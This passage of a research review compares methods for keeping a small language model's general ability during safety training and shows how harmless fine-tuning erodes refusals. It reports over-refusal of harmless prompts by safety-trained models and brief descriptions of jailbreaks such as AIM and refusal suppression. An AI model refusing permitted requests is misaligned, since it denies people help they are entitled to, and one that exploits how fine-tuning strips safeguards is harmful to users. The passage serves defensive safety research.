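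Each cell of the table gives the loss of general ability, then the gain on the new task, both in points. A negative loss means general ability improved. Replay here means adding one OpenWebText example for each training example.

| Parameters | Plain LoRA | KL weight 0.01 | KL weight 0.001 | Replay | Replay, KL weight 0.01 | Replay, KL weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.3 / 2.3 | 1.8 / 1.5 | 5.1 / 2.5 | 2.2 / 2.4 | 0.4 / 1.2 | 1.3 / 2.4 |
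| 3 billion | 14.4 / 2.1 | 0.1 / 1.8 | 6.7 / 2.6 | 4.1 / 1.8 | −0.7 / 1.5 | 0.7 / 2.5 |
| 7 billion | 17.1 / 2.6 | 1.0 / 2.2 | 9.7 / 2.7 | 6.8 / 2.6 | −0.1 / 2.0 | 3.7 / 2.7 |
| 14 billion | 20.9 / 2.9 | 2.0 / 1.7 | 11.9 / 3.0 | 8.5 / 2.7 | 0.0 / 1.3 | 5.3 / 2.9 |

Plain LoRA greatly reduced general benchmark performance, although the number of parameters it trained was less than 0.5% of the model's total. The fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored below the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter one. A low-rank correction takes little storage, but adding it to the original weights can change all of them.

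At 1.5 billion parameters, replay with a KL penalty weight of 0.001 cut the loss from 9.3 points to 1.3 without slowing learning. A weight of 0.01 almost eliminated the loss but halved the gain on the new task. With the weaker penalty, tripling the amount of replay reduced the loss only from 1.3 points to 0.9.

The larger models forgot more, contrary to the theory of limited storage. Riemer and colleagues note that earlier studies found conflicting results on this. Their learning rate may have contributed, because they chose it in early runs with the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size, and larger models often need a lower rate. The training tasks also call for brief answers in a fixed style, so part of the drop on HumanEval and IFEval may come from a habit of answering that way rather than from lost knowledge.

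None of the five tasks involved refusals. In safety training, a KL penalty on the new examples would apply mostly to harmful prompts, where it would pull the model back towards complying. A penalty weight that works for headline tasks may therefore be too strong for training refusals.

### Replaying the model's own text

A language model can also write its own replay data. Riemer and colleagues tried this, but the generated text was not varied enough to make a difference. Marek and colleagues had more success in May 2026. They froze a copy of the model before training, sampled text from it and computed the KL penalty on that text instead of on the new task. This penalty discourages changes to old behaviour without directly opposing learning on the new task.

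Their first realistic test used a 205-million-parameter model pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages. They fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text and compared replaying real pretraining pages with replaying pages the model had generated. With the KL penalty, both kinds of text worked about equally well and led to the least forgetting. Ordinary next-token loss on the replayed text led to only slightly more. LoRA without replay learned less mathematics than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

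A chat model is harder to sample from, because it has learned to answer requests and may not write varied requests itself. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the start of a text, and the model produced passages like those in pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program.

They then taught this model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples. To measure forgetting, they averaged scores on MMLU and two other tests of science and general knowledge. A KL penalty almost eliminated the forgetting, whether they computed it on the model's own text or on pretraining data from another model family, OLMo 3. Next-token loss on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning did.

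They suggest that next-token loss makes the model learn the OLMo text as new material, while the KL penalty only penalizes changes to its predictions on that text. On the model's own samples, the two losses push the model in the same direction on average, but next-token loss is noisier. If the old model gave one word a 60% chance and another 40%, next-token loss uses only the word in the sample, while the KL penalty uses both probabilities.

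The Verilog result appears to conflict with the benefit that Riemer and colleagues got from next-token loss on OpenWebText, but the trials differed in model family, task and amount of training. Substitute text may also help more when plain fine-tuning does as much damage as it did in their trial, because any varied text could then keep the model from settling into one style of short answer. For a developer without the original data, a KL penalty on the replayed text looks like the safer choice, because it worked with both sources of text.

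Replay also allowed faster training. In models with 6 million parameters, lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting but required proportionally more steps. With replay, Marek and colleagues could train at a high rate with little forgetting.

Replaying text that resembles web pages may not preserve a chat model's willingness to help. A developer could add the model's own answers to ordinary requests and to harmless prompts that sound dangerous to the safety training data, and compute the KL penalty on those answers. The samples should exclude harmful answers, because replaying them would preserve the behaviour the training is meant to remove.

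### Projecting the safety gradient

Replay and penalties make harmful changes more expensive, whereas gradient projection removes part of each step before the weights move. Take the two-weight model from the theory, with a safety gradient of $(3, 1)$ and a general gradient of $(-1, 1)$. Their dot product is $-2$, so an ordinary safety step raises the general loss. The projection finds the part of the safety gradient that lies along the general gradient and subtracts it:

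$$(3,1) - \frac{-2}{2}\,(-1,1) = (3,1) - (1,-1) = (2,2)$$

The 2 in the denominator is the squared length of $(-1, 1)$. The dot product of $(2, 2)$ with the general gradient is zero, so a step in this direction leaves the general loss unchanged to first order. The dot product of $(2, 2)$ with the original safety gradient is 8, compared with 10 for the full step. With a step size of 0.1, the safety loss falls by 0.8 instead of 1, and the general loss stays level instead of rising by 0.2.

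The subtraction also happens when the two gradients have a positive dot product. If the general gradient were $(1, 1)$, an ordinary safety step would improve both losses. Projection would change that step to $(1, -1)$, which keeps only 2 of the 10 units of safety progress and none of the general improvement. A developer could avoid this by projecting only when the dot product is negative.

Sun and colleagues applied the idea to safety training in February 2026 with OGPSA. The method computes one gradient for each ability to be protected, removes the overlap between these gradients, and subtracts from each safety gradient its components along the resulting directions. To protect helpfulness, the team used 200 examples from UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions with rated answers. For truthfulness, they used 200 from HaluEval, a dataset about invented facts. Because the gradients change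 as the model trains, OGPSA recomputes them every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 in DPO.

The mathematical guarantee holds only for small steps and the chosen reference losses, and only if the weights move exactly along the projected gradient. Common optimizers such as AdamW rescale the step for each weight separately, which can turn the update back towards the protected directions.

### How the methods compare on safety data

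The same study is the most direct comparison of averaging, LoRA and general-data replay in safety training. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B chat models on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. For replay, they mixed in 10,000 UltraFeedback examples. The table shows the SFT results for Qwen2.5-7B. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | StrongREJECT | WildChat | MMLU | IFEval |
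|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 44.8 | 16.0 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 90.5 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 57.3 |
| SFT, then weight averaging | 66.7 | 45.6 | 72.6 | 61.7 |
| SFT with LoRA | 95.5 | 68.8 | 71.5 | 51.4 |
| SFT with general data | 70.4 | 26.6 | 69.9 | 53.4 |
| SFT with OGPSA | 87.4 | 57.6 | 73.2 | 63.0 |

Weight averaging did worse than might be expected from Lin and colleagues' results. It recovered more than half of the lost instruction-following score but erased about half of the gain on StrongREJECT. The result for Llama was similar. A different ratio would shift the balance between the two scores, but refusals may also weaken faster than the simple curvature model predicts.

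LoRA made the model safer than full training did but reduced its instruction following more. Riemer and colleagues likewise found that a low rank alone doesn't prevent forgetting. In the ThinkSafe trials, by contrast, LoRA training on STAR-1 lowered R1-Distill-1.5B's reasoning score only slightly and hardly changed its safety. How much LoRA training changes a model depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as the rank.

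Replaying general data helped least. It gave lower MMLU and IFEval scores than ordinary SFT and a much smaller safety gain. The UltraFeedback examples were long, so adding them raised the input from 4.0 to 25.2 million tokens, and safety examples made up only about 16% of the total. Other models wrote the UltraFeedback answers, so next-token training on them may also have taught Qwen new habits, as the OLMo text apparently did to Llama. The poor result therefore counts more against this replay set than against replay in general.

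OGPSA kept most of the safety gain and nearly all of the general scores. Sun and colleagues report an average gain over ten tests of 33.9% for ordinary SFT and 39.1% for OGPSA. This average is the mean of the relative changes, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the released model scored 3.3%, ordinary SFT 0.8% and OGPSA 3.6%. The gap between the two methods on this test adds 8.5 points to OGPSA's lead in the average, which is only 5.2 points in total, so the IFEval result is better evidence for the method.

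An older projection method, GPM, came close to OGPSA on most of the tests, with 73.0% on MMLU, 61.9% on IFEval and a StrongREJECT score of 86.7. Projecting the gradient may therefore matter more than the details of OGPSA. Sun and colleagues also attacked the models with an automatic search for strings that defeat refusals. The attack succeeded on 32% of the tested requests after ordinary SFT and 26% after OGPSA, so projection did not open an obvious new weakness.

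The study also includes two small models:

| Model | Training | StrongREJECT | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | None | 38.4 | 37.1 | 22.6 |
| | SFT | 86.5 | 36.6 | 17.2 |
| | SFT with OGPSA | 85.4 | 38.0 | 23.8 |
| | DPO | 74.8 | 36.8 | 16.1 |
| | DPO with OGPSA | 80.0 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 43.1 | 65.4 | 54.7 |
| | SFT | 69.2 | 63.1 | 51.4 |
| | SFT with OGPSA | 66.9 | 63.9 | 54.0 |
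| | DPO | 59.8 | 64.6 | 52.5 |
| | DPO with OGPSA | 64.4 | 64.5 | 52.9 |

At 0.5 billion parameters, OGPSA restored the instruction following that ordinary SFT had damaged. The model followed the instructions in 129 of IFEval's 541 prompts after SFT with OGPSA and 93 after ordinary SFT, a difference of almost three standard errors. Ordinary SFT also lowered the model's score on a test about stereotypes from 94.4 to 79.3, while SFT with OGPSA raised it to 96.7. At 3 billion parameters, ordinary SFT did less damage, and the differences on MMLU and IFEval are small enough to be chance. The score on a multiple-choice test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness was slightly lower with OGPSA.

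The reference examples determine what the method protects. In DPO trials at 7 billion parameters, the SimpleQA score was 1.9% when the team protected only helpfulness and 3.2% when it protected only truthfulness. A developer who wants to preserve arithmetic would have to include arithmetic examples. None of the published reference examples cover refusals of harmless prompts. The study's XSTest column doesn't seem to measure them either, because its scores count towards safety and fit the test's 200 unsafe prompts better than its 250 safe ones.

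### Protecting what each layer computes

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use projection in a different way. Their method, NSPO, protects the outputs that each layer computes on general text. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. If the columns of $K$ hold the inputs that general text produces, the method allows only changes $\Delta$ for which

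$$\Delta K = 0, \quad \text{so that} \quad (W + \Delta)K = WK.$$

Such changes lie in the null space of $K$. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and general text always gives it equal inputs, such as $(1, 1)$. Changing its weights by $(0.3, -0.3)$ then leaves its output on general text the same, because the two changes cancel. If a harmful prompt produces the input $(1, 0)$, the output rises by 0.3, so training can still change how the layer responds to that prompt. Unlike OGPSA's guarantee, this one holds for steps of any size, as long as the inputs to the layer stay the same.

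In practice the protection is approximate, because a thousand general examples contain far more tokens than a layer has input dimensions. They usually use every direction at least slightly, which leaves no exact null space. Niu and colleagues therefore allow changes in directions that general text hardly uses. Increasing the number of general examples, or setting a stricter limit on what counts as hardly used, protected general ability better but made the model less safe.

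The team trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models with reinforcement learning on about 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. A 12-billion-parameter safety classifier scored the models' answers. The general examples, a mix of common sense, mathematics and code, were used only to compute the projection.

The next table gives the Qwen results in percent. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench columns are attack success rates, so lower is better. The AlpacaEval column is the win rate against an older 7-billion-parameter model. BFPO trains on preferences about both helpfulness and safety, and W-DOOR combines refusal training with a penalty on harmful answers.

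| Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 13.8 | 41.9 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 94.4 |
| DPO on safety labels | 18.3 | 40.9 | 71.4 | 80.7 | 94.5 |
| BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 71.7 | 83.9 | 95.2 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 70.3 | 57.9 | 76.0 |
| NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 71.7 | 82.0 | 94.3 |

NSPO made Qwen nearly as safe as W-DOOR did, without W-DOOR's 24-point loss on GSM8K. On Llama, it lowered the HarmBench rate from 7.5% to 0.2% and left MMLU and GSM8K scores about the same, while DPO on safety labels lowered that model's scores by 6 points on MMLU and 13 on GSM8K. Some of NSPO's safety gain probably comes from reinforcement learning with a strong classifier, which the DPO baseline lacked. But when the team removed both the projection and the KL penalty, the model became safe and lost much of its general ability, so the projection does seem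 to protect that ability.

With a KL penalty in place of the projection, the model kept its general ability but became much less safe. Niu and colleagues argue that the penalty pulls the model back towards an unsafe reference. They give the penalty's weight as 0.1 in their description of the experiment but as 0.001 in their list of settings, so its strength is unclear. In the trials by Riemer and colleagues, a weight of 0.1 prevented most learning and 0.001 prevented none. The comparison may therefore show only that this penalty was too strong.

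The classifier scores answers only on safety, not helpfulness, so a model could score well by refusing too much. The main tests don't measure refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell by 2.9 points, more than two standard errors, which could be an early sign of over-refusal.

### What each method needs

The table compares the methods by what they require and which trials tested them. The training times for replay and gradient projection come from Sun and colleagues, and those for the KL penalty and null-space projection come from Niu and colleagues.

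| Method | Extra data | Extra memory | Extra computing | Trials on safety training | Trials on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-data replay | Old, substitute or self-generated text | Little | More than twice the training time with 10,000 long examples | 7 and 8 billion; 3 billion with helpfulness training | 205 million to 14 billion |
| KL penalty | None on new-task text, general text otherwise | A second copy of the model, or almost none with LoRA | About a third more time per step | 7 and 8 billion; 3 billion with helpfulness training | 205 million to 14 billion |
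| Weight penalty | None | A copy of the old weights | Very little | 3 billion with helpfulness training | |
| LoRA | None | Less than full training | Less than full training | 7 and 8 billion; 3 billion with helpfulness training | 205 million to 14 billion |
| Weight averaging | None | A copy of the old weights on disk | None in training, one set of tests per ratio | 7 and 8 billion; 3 billion with helpfulness training | |
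| Gradient projection (OGPSA) | A few hundred general examples | One number per trained weight for each protected ability | 61% more training time | 0.5, 3, 7 and 8 billion | |
| Null-space projection (NSPO) | 1,000 general examples | About 3 gigabytes | 5% to 8% more time per step | 7 and 8 billion | |

Gradient projection needs a manageable amount of memory in a small model. Protecting two abilities in a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, and far less if the developer trains only a LoRA adapter. Null-space projection adds little to each training step, but the published version also needs reinforcement learning and a 12-billion-parameter judge.

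Weight averaging is the natural first method to try for the developer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, since it needs only the two finished models and a few rounds of testing. If every blend that keeps the refusals also keeps the damage to general performance, the developer could next try gradient projection or a KL penalty on the model's own answers to ordinary requests. Evidence from safety training on small models directly supports projection. The KL penalty on replayed text has worked at 1 billion parameters, but only for learning Verilog.

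However, these methods mostly address a loss of benchmark performance that was already small at this size. In the DPO trial by Guan and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept its MMLU and GSM8K scores, so a method that preserves MMLU would have had almost nothing to fix, but the model refused 54 more harmless XSTest prompts. A more useful trial would repeat that training with a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and compare the models at the same attack success rate.

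## How later fine-tuning undoes safety training

Developers often fine-tune a small model again for one job, such as summarising news, and this can weaken its safety even when the new training data is harmless. In one trial, fine-tuning a safety-trained model of 1.5 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) of one jailbreak from 1.3% to 41.0%. Replaying a few hundred safety examples during the later training can prevent most of this loss of safety, but some forms of replay also make the model refuse many more harmless questions.

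### Harmless data, less safe models

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear report of this problem in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on ordinary instruction datasets, and both became more willing to follow harmful instructions. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of test instructions that drew the most harmful kind of answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In further tests on the Llama model, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers.

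The damage also depends on the task. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, taught the Llama 2 7B base model to refuse harmful requests and then tuned copies of it for three harmless tasks. The ASR was 66.0% after training on GSM8K, 46.4% after Python programming and 6.2% after labelling film reviews as positive or negative. This fits earlier work, cited by Fraser and colleagues, in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to weaken safety most. But the low rate for film reviews may partly reflect the length of the answers. A model trained to answer with one word may answer a harmful request the same way, which gives no help even if the model has lost its tendency to refuse.

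### The 1.5-billion-parameter model after an update

Guan and colleagues tested the same kind of update on the models from their DPO trial. They fine-tuned both the safety-trained and released versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with LoRA on 20,000 examples from a cleaned copy of Alpaca. One pass took about 313 steps, roughly seven times as many as the safety training. The table gives percentages before and after the update. AIM is a jailbreak that has the model play an unscrupulous character, and refusal suppression tells the model not to use the usual refusal phrases.

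| Measure | Released model | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, AIM | 83.3 → 84.9 | 1.3 → 41.0 |
| ASR, refusal suppression | 34.9 → 51.9 | 0.3 → 17.0 |
| ASR, direct requests | 6.1 → 20.4 | 0.0 → 8.0 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 47.6 → 30.4 | 69.2 → 32.4 |
| MMLU | 57.6 → 57.2 | 58.2 → 57.6 |
| GSM8K | 61.5 → 41.0 | 62.5 → 36.5 |

The update removed about half of the safety-trained model's advantage on AIM. On refusal suppression, it raised the attack success rate of both models by about 17 points, so the gap between them stayed at 35 points. Safety training therefore still helped after the update, even though the model had become much less safe.

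Over-refusal changed more. After the update, the safety-trained model refused only 5 more of the 250 harmless prompts than the released model, down from 54 more before it. Training on ordinary helpful answers seems to have removed almost all of the extra caution while leaving a good part of the protection against jailbreaks.

The safety-trained model lost 26 points on GSM8K, but the released model also lost 20.5, so the update caused most of the drop. The other 5.5 points are about 11 problems if the test had 200, which could easily be chance. The models may have learned to write less working from Alpaca's answers, which are mostly short. Their MMLU scores hardly changed, which is also evidence against a general loss of ability.

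After both kinds of training, the model gave half as many harmful answers under either jailbreak as the version Alibaba released. It also refused fewer harmless prompts, but it solved far fewer arithmetic problems. A developer might get the same benefit without the arithmetic loss by following the safety training with training on ordinary requests whose answers keep all their working steps, but nobody has tested this at 1.5 billion parameters.

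Larger models were not consistently more stable. On AIM, the ASR of the safety-trained 8-billion-parameter model rose only from 0% to 2.9%, while that of the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 6.7% to 86.9%. On refusal suppression, their ASRs ended at 14.7% and 13.1% respectively, close to the small model's 17.0%. A developer who checks an updated model with only one jailbreak could badly misjudge how much safety it has lost.

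### A hundred examples to break it, ten to repair it

Fine-tuning on far fewer than 20,000 examples can undo safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training all the weights of the Llama-3.1-8B chat model on 100 Alpaca examples for 25 steps raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the model lost its safety training more slowly, with an ASR of 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

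Full fine-tuning lowered this model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0%, close to guessing, after 5,000. These drops make it hard to accept the paper's description of the accompanying loss of general ability as mild. With LoRA, the score was still 65.3% after 5,000 examples. The full fine-tuning was evidently harsh, and a lower learning rate may preserve more of both the model's safety and its knowledge.

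The lost safety was easy to restore. The team had given some versions of the models extra safety training, and these began with an ASR of zero. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to zero after an update with 100 harmless examples, and fifty did so after an update with 5,000. Without more training, making each answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered one version's ASR from 59.6% to 2.1%. This agrees with the theory that safety training mainly changes how an answer opens.

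The team also tried to locate the change inside the model. They copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the updated one at the first word of the answer, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is limited evidence of where the change happened, because a model computes its next-word probabilities directly from the final layer's output. Copying that output would transfer most of the preference wherever in the network the change had happened.

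A repair with ten examples should be tested for over-refusal before anyone relies on it. The team's general tests after the repair used multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which reveal little about refusals in conversation. When Xie and colleagues trained a reasoning model on ten STAR-1 examples, it refused most harmless XSTest prompts.

### Which safety examples to add

Developers can also try to prevent the loss by mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate of very harmful answers fell from 31.8% to about 20–22%, still far above the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 examples worked no better than adding 250.

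In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested whether choosing safety examples more carefully would make them more effective. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus a small selection from the 2,483 safety examples published with "Safety-Tuned LLaMAs". A classifier sorted the safety examples by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the answer refused it. In a first comparison with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful instructions reduced harmfulness most.

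The team then chose refusals that covered many categories of harm. One method drew equal numbers at random from each category. For each category, another method picked the refusals closest in meaning to labelled examples from a second dataset. The table gives the average harmfulness of the model's answers on a scale from 0 to 4. Without any safety examples, it was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals, equal numbers per category | Refusals, most similar to each category |
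|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.44 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Pham and colleagues report up to 41% less harmfulness with 0.05% more training data. The 41% matches the drop in harmfulness from 2.37 to 1.39 with 100 examples, so the baseline is a model with no safety data. Compared with using 100 random examples, the reduction is 24.5%. The 100 examples are also 0.5% of the 20,000 training examples, not 0.05%.

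The 1.39 may also partly reflect luck, since it comes from a single selection and the same method did slightly worse with 150 examples than with 100. The team repeated the draw of equal numbers per category several times, which gives a more dependable estimate of 1.59 with 100 examples, or 14% below random choice. That advantage nearly disappears by 500 examples. Since 250 random examples beat 150 carefully chosen ones, a developer with plenty of safety data can add more of it instead, as long as over-refusal stays acceptable. In this trial too, over-refusal rose with the number of safety examples.

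"Llama 2 7B" normally refers to Meta's pretrained model, not the chat version. If the team used it, the model had little safety training to forget, and the main experiment shows how quickly a model learns to refuse. The team's shorter tests on chat models are more direct evidence about forgetting. With 100 examples, choosing refusals by category rather than at random lowered harmfulness by 16% for the Llama 3 chat model and by 11% for Qwen2.5.

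### Supervised replay and output matching

When safety examples are replayed, the model can train on the refusals themselves, as in ordinary SFT, or learn to keep its output close to what the original model would have produced on the same examples. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, October 2026) separated the two. Its loss followed the three-term objective used to protect general skills, with safety examples as the replay data, but replaced the KL penalty with the average squared difference between the logits of the model in training and those of the original model on the replayed examples. Logits are the scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The study used a factorial design, switching the replay loss and the logit penalty on or off independently, which gave four kinds of training.

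The chat models Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were trained with LoRA on three tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, plus the same 500 replay examples. Of the replay examples, 350 paired harmful requests with refusals and 150 paired harmless requests with helpful answers.

The next table gives percentages averaged over three task orders. The ASR comes from 240 direct HarmBench requests, and over-refusal from 500 prompts in the harder subset of OR-Bench.

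| Training | Mistral, ASR | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, ASR | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Task data only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Output matching | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Compared with the original model, supervised replay lowered Mistral's ASR by 51.1 points but raised over-refusal by 53.4. Output matching lowered the ASR by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. It did prevent the erosion of safety, since the ASR was 23 points lower than after training on the task data alone. But it could not make Mistral much safer than the original model, which answered half of the harmful requests.

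The two signals partly work against each other. Supervised replay cut Mistral's ASR by 68.6 points when added to plain task training, but by only 39.6 points when added to output matching. But models trained with both signals refused fewer harmless prompts than models trained with supervised replay alone. The difference was modest on OR-Bench and larger on XSTest, where over-refusal fell from 28.0% to 17.3% for Mistral and from 24.9% to 10.5% for Llama.

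Scores on the new tasks did not reflect these changes. For instance, Mistral's code-completion score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training. A developer who checked only the task score and the ASR would choose supervised replay without noticing that the model refused two thirds of the harmless OR-Bench prompts.

Part of that over-refusal may come from the choice of replay examples. The harmful requests were all plainly worded, while the harmless ones were all written in the style of a jailbreak. A model could therefore succeed on these examples by refusing any plain question about a sensitive subject, and XSTest and OR-Bench are made up of such questions. WildJailbreak's plainly worded harmless requests, which resemble harmful ones, would have been a natural addition. Raising the share of harmless jailbreak-style requests from 30% to 50% lowered Mistral's OR-Bench refusals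 by 11 to 15 points in two task orders and raised its ASR by 1 to 6 points.

The order of the tasks also mattered. After training without replay, Llama's attack success rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across the six task orders, with the highest rates when science questions came last. Later updates may therefore make a model fail a safety test it had passed.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured whether each model kept its refusal direction, the direction in its activations that best separates harmful from harmless prompts. Output matching left Mistral's direction nearly unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original, while supervised replay reduced the similarity to 0.718. Supervised replay still produced a far safer model, so measuring the refusal direction cannot replace testing the model's answers.

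### Output matching at 2 billion parameters

The best evidence for replay in a small model comes from Alssum and colleagues. They safety-trained the base version of Gemma-2-2B and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 GSM8K problems. The ASR was 78.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, but 4.0% when the model was also trained to match its earlier logits on 250 stored safety examples. The model trained with replay solved 32.6% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 30.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, so replay did not appear to reduce task performance.

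The 78.8% may overstate the effect of harmless data, because Alssum and colleagues mixed 10% harmful examples into the task data by default in the second half of their study and don't state whether they did so in the Gemma trial. For Llama 2 7B, they report that output matching lowered the ASR from 66.0% to 0.5% with clean data and from 76.7% to 2.3% with mixed data. With mixed data, storing 50 examples instead of 250 raised the ASR only to 3.5%.

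Output matching made these models very safe but left Mistral answering nearly half of the harmful requests, probably because the studies used different reference models. Alssum and colleagues matched the outputs of a model that had just been safety-trained, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado matched those of the released Mistral. The method preserves the reference model's behavior, including its faults. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by Guan and colleagues, it would probably preserve the resistance to jailbreaks and might also preserve the over-refusal. The developer could avoid preserving the over-refusal by matching the safety-trained model on harmful prompts and the released model on harmless ones.

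Over-refusal rose in this study too. With the mixed data, Llama 2 7B refused 1.3% of harmless prompts across three tests after ordinary fine-tuning and 14.4% with output matching. Another variant stores no safety examples and instead keeps the model's last-layer activations on the task data close to their earlier values. With this variant, the model refused only 3.0% of harmless prompts and had an ASR of 2.7%. The variant failed when harmful examples made up 20% of the data, but that may not matter to a developer who controls the training data. It was less effective on Gemma, where the ASR was 11.1%.

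### What a small-model repeat should test

No one has run the factorial trial on a model of up to 4 billion parameters. A useful repeat would keep its four kinds of training and change several other things:

- **The starting model.** It should include a 1.5-billion-parameter model just after safety training and the released version of the same model. Updating both, as Guan and colleagues did, separates the forgetting of safety from the other effects of the update.
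- **The number of replay examples.** Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always used 500. The results at 7 billion parameters suggest that 50 might do, but a small model may forget faster or over-refuse sooner.
- **The harmless replay examples.** One set should contain plainly worded look-alikes and another only the jailbreak-style prompts, with the number of refusals held constant.
- **How much the weights can change.** The original trial fixed the LoRA rank at 16 and did not test full fine-tuning, which destroyed safety much faster than LoRA in *When Safety Routing Breaks*.
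- **The tests.** Direct requests alone would miss most of the loss that Guan and colleagues found under AIM. The repeat also needs XSTest or OR-Bench, MMLU and GSM8K, because scores on the new task show neither over-refusal nor a loss of arithmetic.

The basic comparison uses one update task, three random seeds, and replay sets of 50, 150 and 500 examples. It takes 30 training runs per starting model, 3 without replay and 27 with it, which is feasible at 1.5 billion parameters. Using several seeds matters because Guan and colleagues report only one run of each update.
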